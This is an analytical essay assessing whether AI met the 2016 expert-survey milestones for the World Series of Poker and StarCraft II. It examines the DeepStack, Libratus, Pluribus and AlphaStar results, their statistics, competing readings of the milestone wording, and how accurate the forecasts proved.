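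Bowling, the poker specialist, expected success at the game sooner than the general researchers did. The middle of his range is May 2017, and the median survey respondent gave poker only a 10% chance by then. He also spoke a year before the survey, without knowing that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. Part of the gap must come from a difference in the questions, though. Bowling was talking about no-limit hold'em, which researchers then studied as a two-player game, while the survey asked about the World Series of Poker. A respondent who agreed with him about the two-player game could still have given a later date for a tournament with full tables.

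The players accepted as firmly as any researcher that machines would overtake them, but they misjudged when. Polk is the clearest example. He was right about the long run in 2015, but in 2017 he misjudged the next three weeks. He knew poker well enough to judge how good the humans were, but the uncertain part was how fast the programs were improving, and the people who built them were better placed to judge that. This explanation is only plausible, because there is just one dated forecast from a researcher.

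For StarCraft, the forecasting site's 50% date was August 2019, almost two years before the survey's earliest 50% date of May 2021. This doesn't show that the site's members were better forecasters, because they could update their answers for more than two years after the survey closed and were forecasting an easier event. The survey asked about a program that could compete with the best players while working from video. The AIIDE organisers' pessimistic 2015 verdict isn't comparable with these forecasts, because it included no forecast date and was about Brood War.

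### How quotations distort the record

A collection like this one depends heavily on what journalists chose to print and what later writers chose to repeat. Polk seems to have foreseen the outcome if he is quoted from April 2015, when he said computers would win, but not if he is quoted from January 2017. Both quotations are accurate. A writer who wants to show that experts underestimate AI will use the second and usually leave out the first, because agreeing that something will happen one day is not very newsworthy.

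When Bowling's group solved limit hold'em, he told Inside Science that no-limit would probably never be solved. This forecast can look wrong if "solved" is misread as "won by a program", because programs were beating professionals at no-limit two years later. A program can beat every human without coming close to solving the game. In a different interview, Bowling had correctly forecast that programs would beat humans.

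People with a stake in the match also supplied most of the poker quotations. The players were expected to sound confident, and the university that built the program had a better story if it won as a 4-to-1 outsider. The survey has its own problems, but it recorded the answers of everyone who replied. A reporter who called only one of its more extreme respondents in 2016 would have got a quotation that poorly represented what researchers expected.

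## When could AI have won the World Series of Poker?

The World Series of Poker admits only people, so the evidence on this milestone comes from matches that researchers arranged. Three programs may have reached it: DeepStack in December 2016, Libratus in January 2017 and Pluribus in 2019. All three beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, the game played in the Main Event, but none did so in a tournament, and the first two faced only one opponent at a time.

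### Two wins at heads-up poker

The Alberta group tested DeepStack online against 33 professionals from 17 countries between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The group asked each player to complete 3,000 hands, but only 11 did, and the 33 played 44,852 hands in total. According to Moravčík and colleagues, DeepStack won 49 big blinds per 100 hands, and professionals consider 5 a sizable margin.

The group also measured the result with AIVAT, a method that removes some of the luck. If the program gets very strong cards, for example, AIVAT subtracts what those cards are worth on average. The adjusted win rate was 48.6, more than 20 standard errors above zero, so luck can't explain the win.

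Weak opposition might explain why DeepStack won by so much. A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands, and these professionals lost about two thirds as fast. The 11 who finished did better but still lost 39 big blinds per 100 hands. The only money on offer was prizes of C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 for the top three finishers, so a player who had fallen far behind had little reason to concentrate. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the rival program Libratus, object that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in heads-up poker and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs. The size of the losses supports their first objection.

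Libratus's four opponents were all heads-up specialists, and they had better reasons to try. They shared a prize pool of $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus beat all four and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands overall. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 4. They treat the hands as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides changed their play during the match, but a lead of three and a half standard errors would still be significant after a modest correction. January 2017 is therefore a safe date for heads-up no-limit, though December 2016 is defensible.

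Heads-up play is only the last stage of a tournament, when two players remain, and the methods behind DeepStack and Libratus don't automatically work with more players. Both programs approximate a Nash equilibrium, whose guarantee holds only against a single opponent. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with a toy game in which several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes a place in it, the points will probably not be evenly spaced.

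### Six players

Brown and Sandholm developed Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook to play six-player no-limit hold'em. It first learned a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself. During a hand, it searches a limited distance ahead for a better strategy. Beyond that distance, it assumes each player may use any of four strategies: the rough one, or a version of it that folds more often, calls more often or raises more often. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that limiting the search cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. The rough strategy took eight days to compute on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

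This method doesn't guarantee good play against five opponents, so the case for Pluribus rests on its results. In one experiment, a single copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The 13 professionals had each won at least $1 million at poker and included all four of Libratus's opponents. In another experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, did the same, but too late to be included in the paper. gwern reported his result in *Pluribus*, a forum thread that quotes the researchers and press reports.

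The table gives win rates in big blinds per 100 hands. The figures for DeepStack and Pluribus include the AIVAT adjustment.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, heads-up | 44,852 | 48.6 | Under 2.5 |
| Libratus | Four specialists, heads-up | 120,000 | 14.7 | About 4 |
| Pluribus, one copy | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
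| Pluribus, five copies | Elias and Ferguson, separately | 10,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Pluribus, five copies | Loeliger | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won more slowly than the two earlier programs. Pluribus played at a six-player table and the others at two-player tables, so their win rates don't show which program is stronger. Brown and Sandholm describe Pluribus's rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands as very high for six-player poker against elite professionals.

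The main weakness is the small number of hands. Pluribus's win rate of 4.8 is slightly less than two standard errors above zero, though Sandholm called the performance superhuman in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement and Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* called the margin decisive. Brown and Sandholm got a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. The two-tailed test that the Alberta group had used, which also allows for the program being worse, would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The players also played 13 hands too many, which Brown and Sandholm left out. Including them would have raised the win rate from 4.8 to 5.1, a large change for 13 hands in 10,000.

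The paper's two experiments are more convincing together than separately. If Pluribus had been no better than its opponents in either, the chance of a combined result this good would have been about 1 in 500. So it was very probably better than the professionals as a group. It is less clear whether it was better than the best of them, since Loeliger's loss was only half a standard error.

There is also some disagreement about how solid its play was. Elias tried an earlier version in the spring of 2019 and found holes, such as bluffing too often. After the researchers retrained it, he said he couldn't find any. But a forum member reported that another professional who took part still thought it had holes, and gwern replied that the players had not exploited them. Brown and Sandholm make a similar argument from the program's steady results over the 12 days. Those results are weak evidence because,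 with so few hands, the standard error of the difference between the first and second halves is about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The humans could have wiped out the program's whole advantage by the end without the results clearly showing it.

### From a cash game to a tournament

Main Event tables seat nine or ten people, but the extra seats are probably not a big obstacle. Each additional player makes the game much larger, but Pluribus's limited search deals with that problem. The difficulties Brown described with adding players were mostly practical, since researchers have to find more professionals who are free at the same time and the program plays fewer of the hands. A tournament program would also need to handle every table size from ten down to two as players go out.

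Changing stack sizes are a harder problem. All six players in Pluribus's games started every hand with 100 big blinds, and both players in DeepStack's and Libratus's games started with 200. The researchers reset the stacks so that each hand would be a separate sample of the same game. In a tournament, one player may have 200 big blinds while the next has eight, and a strategy for one stack size can be badly wrong for the other.

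A lab could try to compute a separate rough strategy for every combination of stack sizes. If it sorted stacks into just five sizes, six players would give 5^6, or 15,625, combinations, which would cost $2.25 million at $144 each. Nine players would give nearly two million combinations, which would cost about $280 million even if each strategy still cost $144. A better solution would be one program that takes the stacks into account as it plays. DeepStack already did some of this, because its neural network received the size of the pot as a fraction of the players' stacks. The problem looks solvable, but none of the three programs had to solve it to win its match.

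Prizes matter less than one might expect, because the milestone is about winning. Imagine that three equally good players remain, with equal stacks, and that the prizes are $50, $30 and $20. One of them can bet everything against another. The loser goes out with $20, and the winner has two thirds of the chips. If a player's chance of taking first place equals their share of the chips, the winner of the hand can expect 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 = $43.33. Each player could expect $33.33 before the hand, so the bet is worth making only if the chance p of winning it satisfies

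43.33p + 20(1 − p) > 33.33,

which means that p has to be above 57%. A program that had learned only to win chips would accept the bet at 51% and lose money on average. But a player who cared only about first place should accept it at 51% too, since a 51% chance of having two thirds of the chips is slightly better than holding one third. Ignoring the prizes would therefore reduce a program's earnings without necessarily reducing its chance of the title. It would still need to allow for opponents who become cautious when a prize is close.

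Katja Grace, who had led the 2016 survey, wrote in 2020 that a win at hold'em did not clearly show that AI could win the World Series, because the event includes several kinds of poker. She didn't know the games well enough to say whether Omaha (in which players get more private cards) or seven-card stud (in which some of each player's cards are face up) would be hard for a program that could already play hold'em.

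One reader who had played all three games thought this shouldn't matter much. He would have taken the question to mean the Main Event, which is hold'em only. He expected stud to be easier for programs because its bets have fixed sizes, as in limit hold'em, and Omaha to be about as hard as hold'em. He added that the leading poker programs weren't designed to learn other variants without a lot of human adjustment. That matters if a single program has to play every variant, but the survey asked what a leading lab could do in a year, which is a long time to adjust a program whose main computation takes eight days.

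Another reader accepted that programs had met the standard for two players but thought they would probably need another level of improvement to have a reasonable chance at the World Series, which is played in person at tables of nine or ten. Pluribus's opponents played from home with no time limit, and the program had no access to their faces or the timing of their decisions. Speed would not be a problem, since Pluribus took about 20 seconds a hand against copies of itself, roughly half as long as professionals usually need. Being unable to read opponents' body language is a handicap, though a computer would have no body language for them to read either.

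The most serious objection in the replies was that a program would not take full advantage of weak players. Professionals make much of their money by spotting an opponent's mistakes and adjusting their play to exploit them. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and never does this, and Libratus hardly did it at all. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random only breaks even on average against someone who always picks rock, while picking paper wins every time. Similarly, the reader argued, a professional would adjust to make extra money from someone who plays 95% of their hands, but a program like Pluribus would not.

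In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, many bad plays lose money even to an opponent who doesn't try to exploit them. Neither DeepStack nor Libratus tried to exploit its opponents, but DeepStack won more than three times as fast against a mixed group of professionals as Libratus did against specialists. This is only a rough comparison, because the programs were different. Pluribus would probably win plenty of chips from the amateurs in the Main Event, but the best professionals might win them faster. A program could therefore be better than every professional at a table of professionals and still be less likely than some of them to win a tournament full of amateurs. The published experiments can't settle this, because all the human players in them were professionals.

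### How good is "well enough to win"?

Luck makes the survey's phrase hard to take literally. Suppose 5,000 people enter a tournament. The winner ends up with 5,000 times the starting stack, which takes a little over 12 doublings. A player with an even chance of succeeding at each doubling wins one such tournament in 5,000. A player with a 60% chance each time, which is a large advantage, wins about one in 530 and would have to enter about 370 to have an even chance of winning at least once. To have an even chance of winning a single tournament, a player would need a chance of nearly 95% at each doubling. These numbers are only an illustration, but no reasonable choice of numbers would make one player likely to win.

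If "well enough to win" the World Series means being likely to win, no human plays that well, and no program ever will. Merely having some chance of winning is far too low a standard. The reader who doubted that programs were ready for full tables said that he would win the World Series himself a small percentage of the time, although he would have practically no chance in the kind of match that researchers use.

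A more useful standard is whether the program plays at least as well as the people most likely to win. Ferguson allows a direct comparison, because he won the Main Event in 2000 and has won six World Series events in all. Pluribus beat him by 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, but the standard error was 2.0, so his result alone is weak evidence. His Main Event win was also 19 years old by then. The group results are better evidence that Pluribus had the skill of a leading contender, at least at a table of six with equal stacks.

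A program that could play all the variants would have a better chance of winning if any World Series event counted. If it could somehow enter 74 tournaments like the hypothetical one in a single summer, its chance of winning at least one would rise from about 0.2% to 13%. It would still probably win none, so even a whole summer of results would be poor evidence of how well it played. Long matches with resets and luck adjustments measure skill better, even though they are less like the World Series.

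### When did it become feasible?

The survey's forecasts were about feasibility, which can come up to a year before a public result. Brown and Sandholm's paper, which showed that an AI could beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em, appeared on 11 July 2019. By that reasoning, the task was feasible by July 2018 or a little before, since the journal received the paper on 31 May 2019 and the matches were probably over by then.

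This argument assumes that the group spent the last year mostly carrying out a plan. If the group made an unexpected discovery during that year, a lab starting in July 2018 might not have made the same discovery in time, and a date closer to July 2019 would be fairer. But Brown and Sandholm had already published a two-player version of the main new ingredient, limited search, in 2018. So the earlier date is reasonable, though the later one is easier to defend.

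By the same rule, beating professionals at heads-up poker was arguably feasible by December 2015 or January 2016, several months before the survey. The respondent who gave a 90% chance that a leading lab could already do it may have been right about heads-up poker. But the question was about the World Series, and few people would use that name for a series of matches between two players.

Most people who have since had to judge the milestone accept that Pluribus met it. Zhang and colleagues count it as met in July 2019, so they dropped it from their own survey that autumn. They describe the achievement as beating top human players at Texas hold'em, which is easier than what the original wording required. Two of them, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had worked with Grace on the 2016 survey, so even that survey's organisers did not agree on what would satisfy the milestone.

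In a post for AI Impacts, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones and also marked the poker one as true. He assessed whether each had happened by February 2023, which he treated as 5.5 years after the survey plus the year a lab would need. His verdict therefore doesn't establish when AI first succeeded, since it is consistent with both 2019 and 2022. He also warns that his judgements were somewhat subjective.

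Their answer is reasonable if the milestone stands for elite skill at the kind of poker most people play. July 2019 is then the best date for a public demonstration, and the two earlier heads-up wins do not count because they left out the difficulties of playing several opponents. Under a strict reading, Pluribus's matches are not enough, because they had no changing stacks, full tables or amateurs. A well-funded lab that started from Pluribus in July 2019 could probably have dealt with the first two within a year, because the program cost little to train. It is more doubtful that the lab could have matched the best professionals at exploiting amateurs, because Brown and Sandholm wrote that existing methods needed far too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses. The feasibility dates in the table are inferred from the one-year rule, except those for the strict readings, which are estimates.

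| Reading | Evidence | Public demonstration | Feasible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: beat professionals heads-up | DeepStack | December 2016 | December 2015 |
| Loose: beat heads-up specialists | Libratus | January 2017 | January 2016 |
| Loose: beat elite professionals at a table of six | Pluribus | July 2019 | July 2018 |
| Strict: play the Main Event as well as its leading contenders | Indirect, from Pluribus | Not established by these matches | Perhaps July 2019, if weak opponents are not a serious problem |
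| Strict: do the same in every World Series variant | Hold'em results only | Not established by these matches | Uncertain, and no earlier than for the Main Event |

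## Has AI met the survey's StarCraft condition?

The survey defined success more exactly for StarCraft than for poker, where respondents had to guess what would count. A program had to play StarCraft II against the best human players, win at least half the games and work from a video of the screen. The main candidate, DeepMind's AlphaStar, beat two professionals in December 2018 and reached the top league of the game's online rankings in 2019. In all those games it received data straight from the game instead of a video, and the only evidence that it ever beat one of the very best players is a handful of forum posts. AI had met a loose version of the milestone by January 2019, but AlphaStar did not meet the strict version, though a lab might have been able to meet it.

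### Ten wins and a loss

Before a game of StarCraft II, each player picks one of three "races": Protoss, Terran or Zerg. The races have different units and need different strategies, so professionals tend to specialise in one. The first version of AlphaStar played only Protoss.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the program, describes two stages of training. A neural network first learned to imitate people from recordings of their games. Copies of it then played one another for 14 days in what DeepMind called a league. A program that practises only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies without improving overall, because strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. DeepMind therefore kept old versions in the league as opponents for new ones. Each version played up to 200 years' worth of games.

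AlphaStar beat its first two professional opponents, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. TLO is a Zerg specialist and had to play Protoss, though DeepMind put him at Grandmaster level with that race too (Grandmaster is the highest of the seven leagues in the online rankings). MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the same map.

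A program that was only as good as its opponents would win ten games in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. AlphaStar clearly met the 50% standard against these two players under these conditions, but neither player was the best in the world. The 2018 world champion was Joona Sotala, a Finnish Zerg player known as Serral. The format also made weaknesses hard to exploit. According to AI Impacts, the two professionals faced a different version of the program in every game, so a trick that worked in one game might have failed in the next.

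MaNa played AlphaStar again, live, on 24 January 2019. The December version could see every visible unit on the map at once, but the new one had to move a camera around, as people do. MaNa won by exploiting an obvious failure in how it managed its units. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar had lost as soon as one of its superhuman advantages was gone.

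That may be right, but the camera version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa. On DeepMind's internal ratings, it was almost as strong as a version without a camera. Rick Korzekwa, who analysed the matches for AI Impacts, suspected that the camera and the short training explained the loss better than a flaw common to all the versions. One game is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

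### Was AlphaStar just faster?

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It concluded that the program won through better decisions, not through faster clicking or its view of the map. Many players who watched the recordings disagreed. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used keys that repeat a command very quickly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

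Korzekwa looked at what the actions were. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa had both the higher average (270 actions a minute against 180) and the higher five-second peak (615 against 495). But he reached that peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little. AlphaStar reached its peak in the middle of a battle, while moving units individually, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground, all without a misclick.

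He then reviewed 15 recordings of professionals playing each other. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he found no clear case above 400 to 450. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar reached a five-second peak of nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa concluded that it had probably won through speed, although he thought this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics claimed. His sample is small, and he had to judge which actions belonged to a battle. But the gap is large, and DeepMind's clarification also supports his conclusion.

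None of this disqualifies AlphaStar under the survey's wording, which set no limit on speed. A program that won by controlling 40 units at once would count if it played from the screen image and beat the players the survey specified. The complaint about speed matters more if winning is taken as a measure of general skill at the game, because some of the skill AlphaStar showed in the December matches was at something no human hand can do.

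### Grandmaster, with limits

DeepMind responded to both complaints with a new version of AlphaStar, which it described in October 2019 in a second post, *AlphaStar* (DeepMind, 2019), and in a *Nature* paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019). The new version had a camera view and played all three races, with a separate neural network for each. It trained for 44 days in a league that now included "exploiters", programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones so that further training could remove them.

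The networks still needed human examples. They first learned from 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone made them better than 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, a version trained without any human data was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent.

A new cap limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. A single action could select a unit, give it an order and choose a target, which the game's counter records as up to three actions. The cap therefore allowed 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count and up to 792 by the game's. If Korzekwa's figures for professionals in combat are comparable with the game's count, the cap alone did not limit the program to human speed.

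In practice, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on its race, while its human opponents averaged 165 to 205. Its peaks were well below theirs, but that comparison has the same problem as the one with MaNa. The highest human figure, 4,166 a minute by a Zerg player, is too fast for anyone to reach by pressing keys separately. Korzekwa noticed that Zerg players produce long runs of identical commands by holding down one key.

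TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, said the program's control was excellent but that it "doesn't feel superhuman". He knew the game and the program well, but he was also a co-author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues accept that there is no agreed standard of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers.

DeepMind also tested how much the cap on actions mattered, using a simplified league with one map and one race. Halving the permitted number of actions reduced the program's rating by 4 points, from 1,540 to 1,536. Cutting it to a tenth reduced the rating to 1,145. Removing the cap also lowered the rating, to 1,392, possibly because the program learned fine control of units at the expense of varied strategies. This is the best evidence that the later AlphaStar didn't depend on speed. However, the opponents in the experiment were other programs, and a speed advantage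 may matter more against people.

### How good were the rankings?

AlphaStar played on Blizzard's European server, under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed that they might face it. The server matches players of similar strength and gives each one a rating, much like a chess rating. The table shows the results for the final version.

| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Games won |
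|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

AlphaStar won 61 of the 90 games, but this doesn't satisfy the "at least half" condition, because the server chose its opponents and they weren't the best players in the world. The ratings are more informative. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues looked up TLO's rating, which averaged 6,336 over his last 200 games. All three AlphaStars were rated lower.

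Under the model behind the ratings, a player rated r beats an opponent rated s with probability Φ((r − s)/568), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The Protoss version would therefore win Φ(−61/568), or 46%, of its games against TLO, while the Terran version would win 31% and the Zerg version 19%. Against one of the world's best players, with a hypothetical rating of 7,000, the Protoss version would win about 10% of its games.

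Thirty games are not many, though, and by the same model the standard error of each rating is roughly 130 to 160 points, so the Protoss version could easily have been stronger than TLO. Scientific American wrote that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans", while a player in *AlphaStar paper is out*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, called these the ratings of a StarCraft commentator, not of a professional, and objected that they came from about a day's worth of practice games. Both descriptions are compatible with the numbers, since ranking above 99.8% of 90,000 ranked players still leaves about 180 people, and the survey asked about the few at the very top.

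Unlike professional matches, the test also gave opponents little chance to study AlphaStar, and they usually did not know what they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues say they did not directly measure how easily people could exploit the program in repeated games. The networks did not change between games, so any weakness would remain in the next game. MaNa said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of the program's weaknesses. AlphaStar's win rate might well have fallen over a long series against the best players as they worked out what it did badly.

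### The reported games with Serral

DeepMind took AlphaStar to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, at the start of November 2019. The news item *Take That, Humans!* describes visitors lining up to play it and losing. Serral seems to have played it there, and he was certainly good enough to count as an opponent under the survey's condition.

The details of AlphaStar's games against Serral are second-hand. In *Video should be free*, a forum thread started by franzji (2019), one member wrote that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 4–1 with both sides playing Zerg, and linked to two posts by TLO. Another replied that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts, which is a serious handicap for someone who gives several commands a second from memory. A third thought that the games had involved Protoss. In *Trap vs Serral Finals Dreamhack last chance*, a thread on Blizzard's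 forum, a player wrote that AlphaStar had won 3–0 as Protoss. Both scores could be right if the 3–0 was part of the 4–1, but then the games were not all Zerg against Zerg.

Even if the 4–1 score is right, five games are too few to show that AlphaStar would win half the games in a proper series against Serral. An equally good player would win at least four games out of five 19% of the time, and Serral's unfamiliar equipment weakens the evidence further. The result is still a reason to doubt that AlphaStar was hopeless against the best players. If it had only the invented one-in-ten chance used above in each game, it would win four or more out of five less than once in 2,000 attempts.

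Forum members who had watched the published ladder games were much less impressed. One wrote that AlphaStar belonged in the lower or middle part of the Grandmaster league, struggled when an opponent attacked in several places at once, and repeatedly fell into the same trap. This resembles what happened when Djem5 played the old Brood War programs, though AlphaStar's results were far better than theirs.

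### A list of units is not a video

Human players see StarCraft on a screen. AlphaStar received an overview map and a list of units, with each unit's position, health and other properties given as numbers. It gave orders by specifying units and coordinates, without using a mouse.

A program that watches a video receives only pixels. It would have to find the units, tell similar types apart when 30 of them overlap in a battle, judge a unit's health from a small bar, and read its own supply of minerals from digits in the corner of the screen. Misreading the screen can ruin an otherwise good decision. The survey specified video, which made reading the picture part of the task, but it did not specify how the program should give its orders.

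The camera view that DeepMind added in 2019 restricted which part of the map AlphaStar could see in full, but the program still received a list of units rather than video. Units outside the camera stayed on the list, with some details of enemy units missing. DeepMind wrote that the camera gave AlphaStar "similar information to what human players would have". This reasonably describes how much the program could see, but does not establish whether it could have found the same information in a picture.

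The camera made the game harder. In one of the paper's experiments, versions of the program trained only by imitation beat the strongest standard built-in opponent in 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one. Losses roughly tripled even though the program still didn't have to recognise units by their appearance.

The table compares AlphaStar's results with each part of the condition.

| Part of the condition | Matches in December 2018 | Ladder games in 2019 | Reported games with Serral |
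|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Yes, but one race and one map | Yes, three races and four maps | Yes |
| Against the best human players | No, strong professionals | No, opponents chosen by the server | Yes |
| Winning at least half | 10 of 10 | 61 of 90, but not against the best | 4 of 5, unconfirmed |
| From a video of the screen | No | No | None of the posts mentions it |

### Could a lab have done it anyway?

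The survey question was only about feasibility, so the milestone could be met without a public demonstration, and DeepMind had little reason to attempt the video version. Its January post lists five things that make StarCraft a challenge for AI, such as hidden information and long-term planning, and reading the screen isn't among them. Once AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, spending a year on video input would have met the survey's condition but taught DeepMind little of what it wanted to learn.

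There is a good argument that the video part was feasible by late 2019. The game can produce a picture with a matching list of units, so a lab could generate as many labelled examples as it liked. The lab could then train one network to turn pictures into lists and pass the lists to a program like AlphaStar. Korzekwa asked people who knew more about machine learning than he did, and his impression in September 2019 was that video input was not out of reach. He therefore treated the survey's forecast as unresolved, but still thought it was reasonable. Training time wasn't an obstacle either, since a lab could fit eight runs of 44 days into a year.

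The survey's wording also made the task easier than DeepMind's in one way, because it did not rule out an advantage in speed. A lab trying only to meet that wording could have dropped the cap on actions and the handicaps that came with it. The versions of AlphaStar that beat MaNa had looser limits, and DeepMind internally estimated their ratings at near 7,000, well above any rating the October versions achieved on the public server. But internal estimates and public ratings may not be comparable, and removing the cap hurt the program in one experiment, so dropping it might not have helped.

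The case against feasibility is that a lab had to replace the list with a video, which could only make the program weaker, while also making the program stronger, because the October version was not clearly a match even for TLO. More training might not have been enough. The player who criticised the ratings on Blizzard's forum also listed those of an earlier version, tested after 27 days of league training: 6,066 for Protoss, 5,621 for Terran and 5,920 for Zerg. Another 17 days raised the average by about 180 points, but the Zerg version's rating fell. The real gain may be smaller, because DeepMind stopped the earlier test while the ratings were still going up.

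Translating pictures into lists would be least reliable in large battles, where units overlap and good decisions matter most. A lab could avoid a separate translator by training the whole program on pictures. But AlphaStar's 12 learning programs each processed about 50,000 steps a second, so training it this way would have required the game to draw hundreds of thousands of pictures every second for weeks.

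Beating the best players looks harder than reading the screen. Computer vision was already a mature field in 2019 and StarCraft's graphics are always the same, whereas nobody had yet shown that a program could compete with someone like Serral in a long series. A lab with DeepMind's resources could probably have solved screen reading in a year, but whether it could have solved both problems is close to a guess.

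The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that AI couldn't meet the condition. If many labs had been trying, the lack of a win over a top-ten player by November 2023, when the Metaculus question closed, would suggest that the task was hard. But if only one lab had tried and then stopped, the result would be the same even if the task was easy.

### Levermore's change of mind

Patrick Levermore published *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) on 1 March 2023. According to a note in the edited version, he changed his view of two milestones on 3 March. These were StarCraft and "Explain", a program that plays a game and concisely explains its moves. The edited table marks StarCraft as false and "Explain" as true.

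Levermore counted ten milestones as met both before and after the change. If both verdicts changed and the total did not, one must have gone from false to true and the other from true to false, so he must have started with StarCraft as true. His scores fit this. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). He took the experts' forecast for StarCraft as 50%, which gives a squared gap of 0.25 either way, so changing that verdict did not affect the average.

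For "Explain", he took the forecast to be 10%. Changing that milestone from false to true raises the squared gap between forecast and outcome from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to an average over 32 milestones. His published score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, which matches that increase after rounding.

He doesn't explain in the note why he changed his mind about StarCraft, and he put his reasons for each verdict in a separate appendix. Either the video condition or the lack of a proper match against the best players would be enough to justify "false".

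However, Levermore counted only public successes, which he says probably makes his total too low. His "false" is therefore correct if the question is whether anyone had publicly met the condition. But the survey asked whether meeting it was feasible, and on that question StarCraft is better left as undecided.

On the loose reading, AlphaStar met the condition when it beat MaNa in December 2018, a result DeepMind announced in January 2019. By the one-year rule, the task was therefore feasible by December 2017. That date seems a little early. The official interface was only four months old, and even in March 2018 the project's leader was unsure whether his program could beat the best players. A lab starting from nothing in December 2017 might not have found the same training methods in time. As with Pluribus, the date of the public result is easier to defend than the date of feasibility a year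 earlier.

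## Did the forecasts for the two games come out too early or too late?

The forecasts were mostly too late, if wins over professionals at a related form of the game count. AlphaStar's StarCraft wins and Libratus's win at two-player poker came before the dates in every version of the corresponding forecasts. Measured against Pluribus's win at six-player poker, the poker forecast was anywhere from six weeks too early to more than two and a half years too late, depending on how the experts' answers are combined. The experts may have been years too early about the strict StarCraft condition, but nobody can yet say.

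The percentages and errors below are new calculations from the published answers, except where a source is credited. The survey team did not produce or check these calculations.

### Where each result falls on the forecast curves

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers gave poker a 50% chance within three years and a 90% chance within 5.5. The Pluribus paper appeared 3.11 years after 31 May 2016, the midpoint of the survey. A straight line between the two points puts the chance by then at

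50 + 40 × (3.11 − 3)/(5.5 − 3) = 52%.

A result at 52% arrived almost exactly when the median respondent expected. A result at 5% would have been surprisingly early, and one at 95% surprisingly late.

For StarCraft, the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within five. DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa after 2.65 years, when the chance by linear interpolation was 10 + 40 × (2.65 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 19%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* dates AlphaStar's success to 2018, because the matches were played that December. Using the December date lowers the figure to 17%, so the five-week delay before the announcement makes little difference.

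The fixed-years answers require more guesswork because their earliest point is ten years out. A constant-rate curve through 70% at ten years gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12 × 3.11), or 31%, by the time Pluribus appeared.

The table shows these positions for each result, first using the public date and then moving it back a year to allow for the survey's definition of "feasible". For StarCraft ranges in the fixed-years column, the lower figure uses the 55% median that Zhang and colleagues report, and the higher one uses the 70% from AI Impacts.

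| Result | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities, a year earlier | Fixed years, a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, January 2017 | About 7% | 8% | Before the survey | Before the survey |
| Pluribus, July 2019 | 52% | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | 19% | 19% to 27% | About 8% | 12% to 18% |
| AlphaStar at Grandmaster level, October 2019 | 29% | 24% to 34% | 16% | 18% to 25% |
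| Strict StarCraft condition, if still unmet in October 2026 | Above 90% | 56% to 71% | 85% | 53% to 68% |

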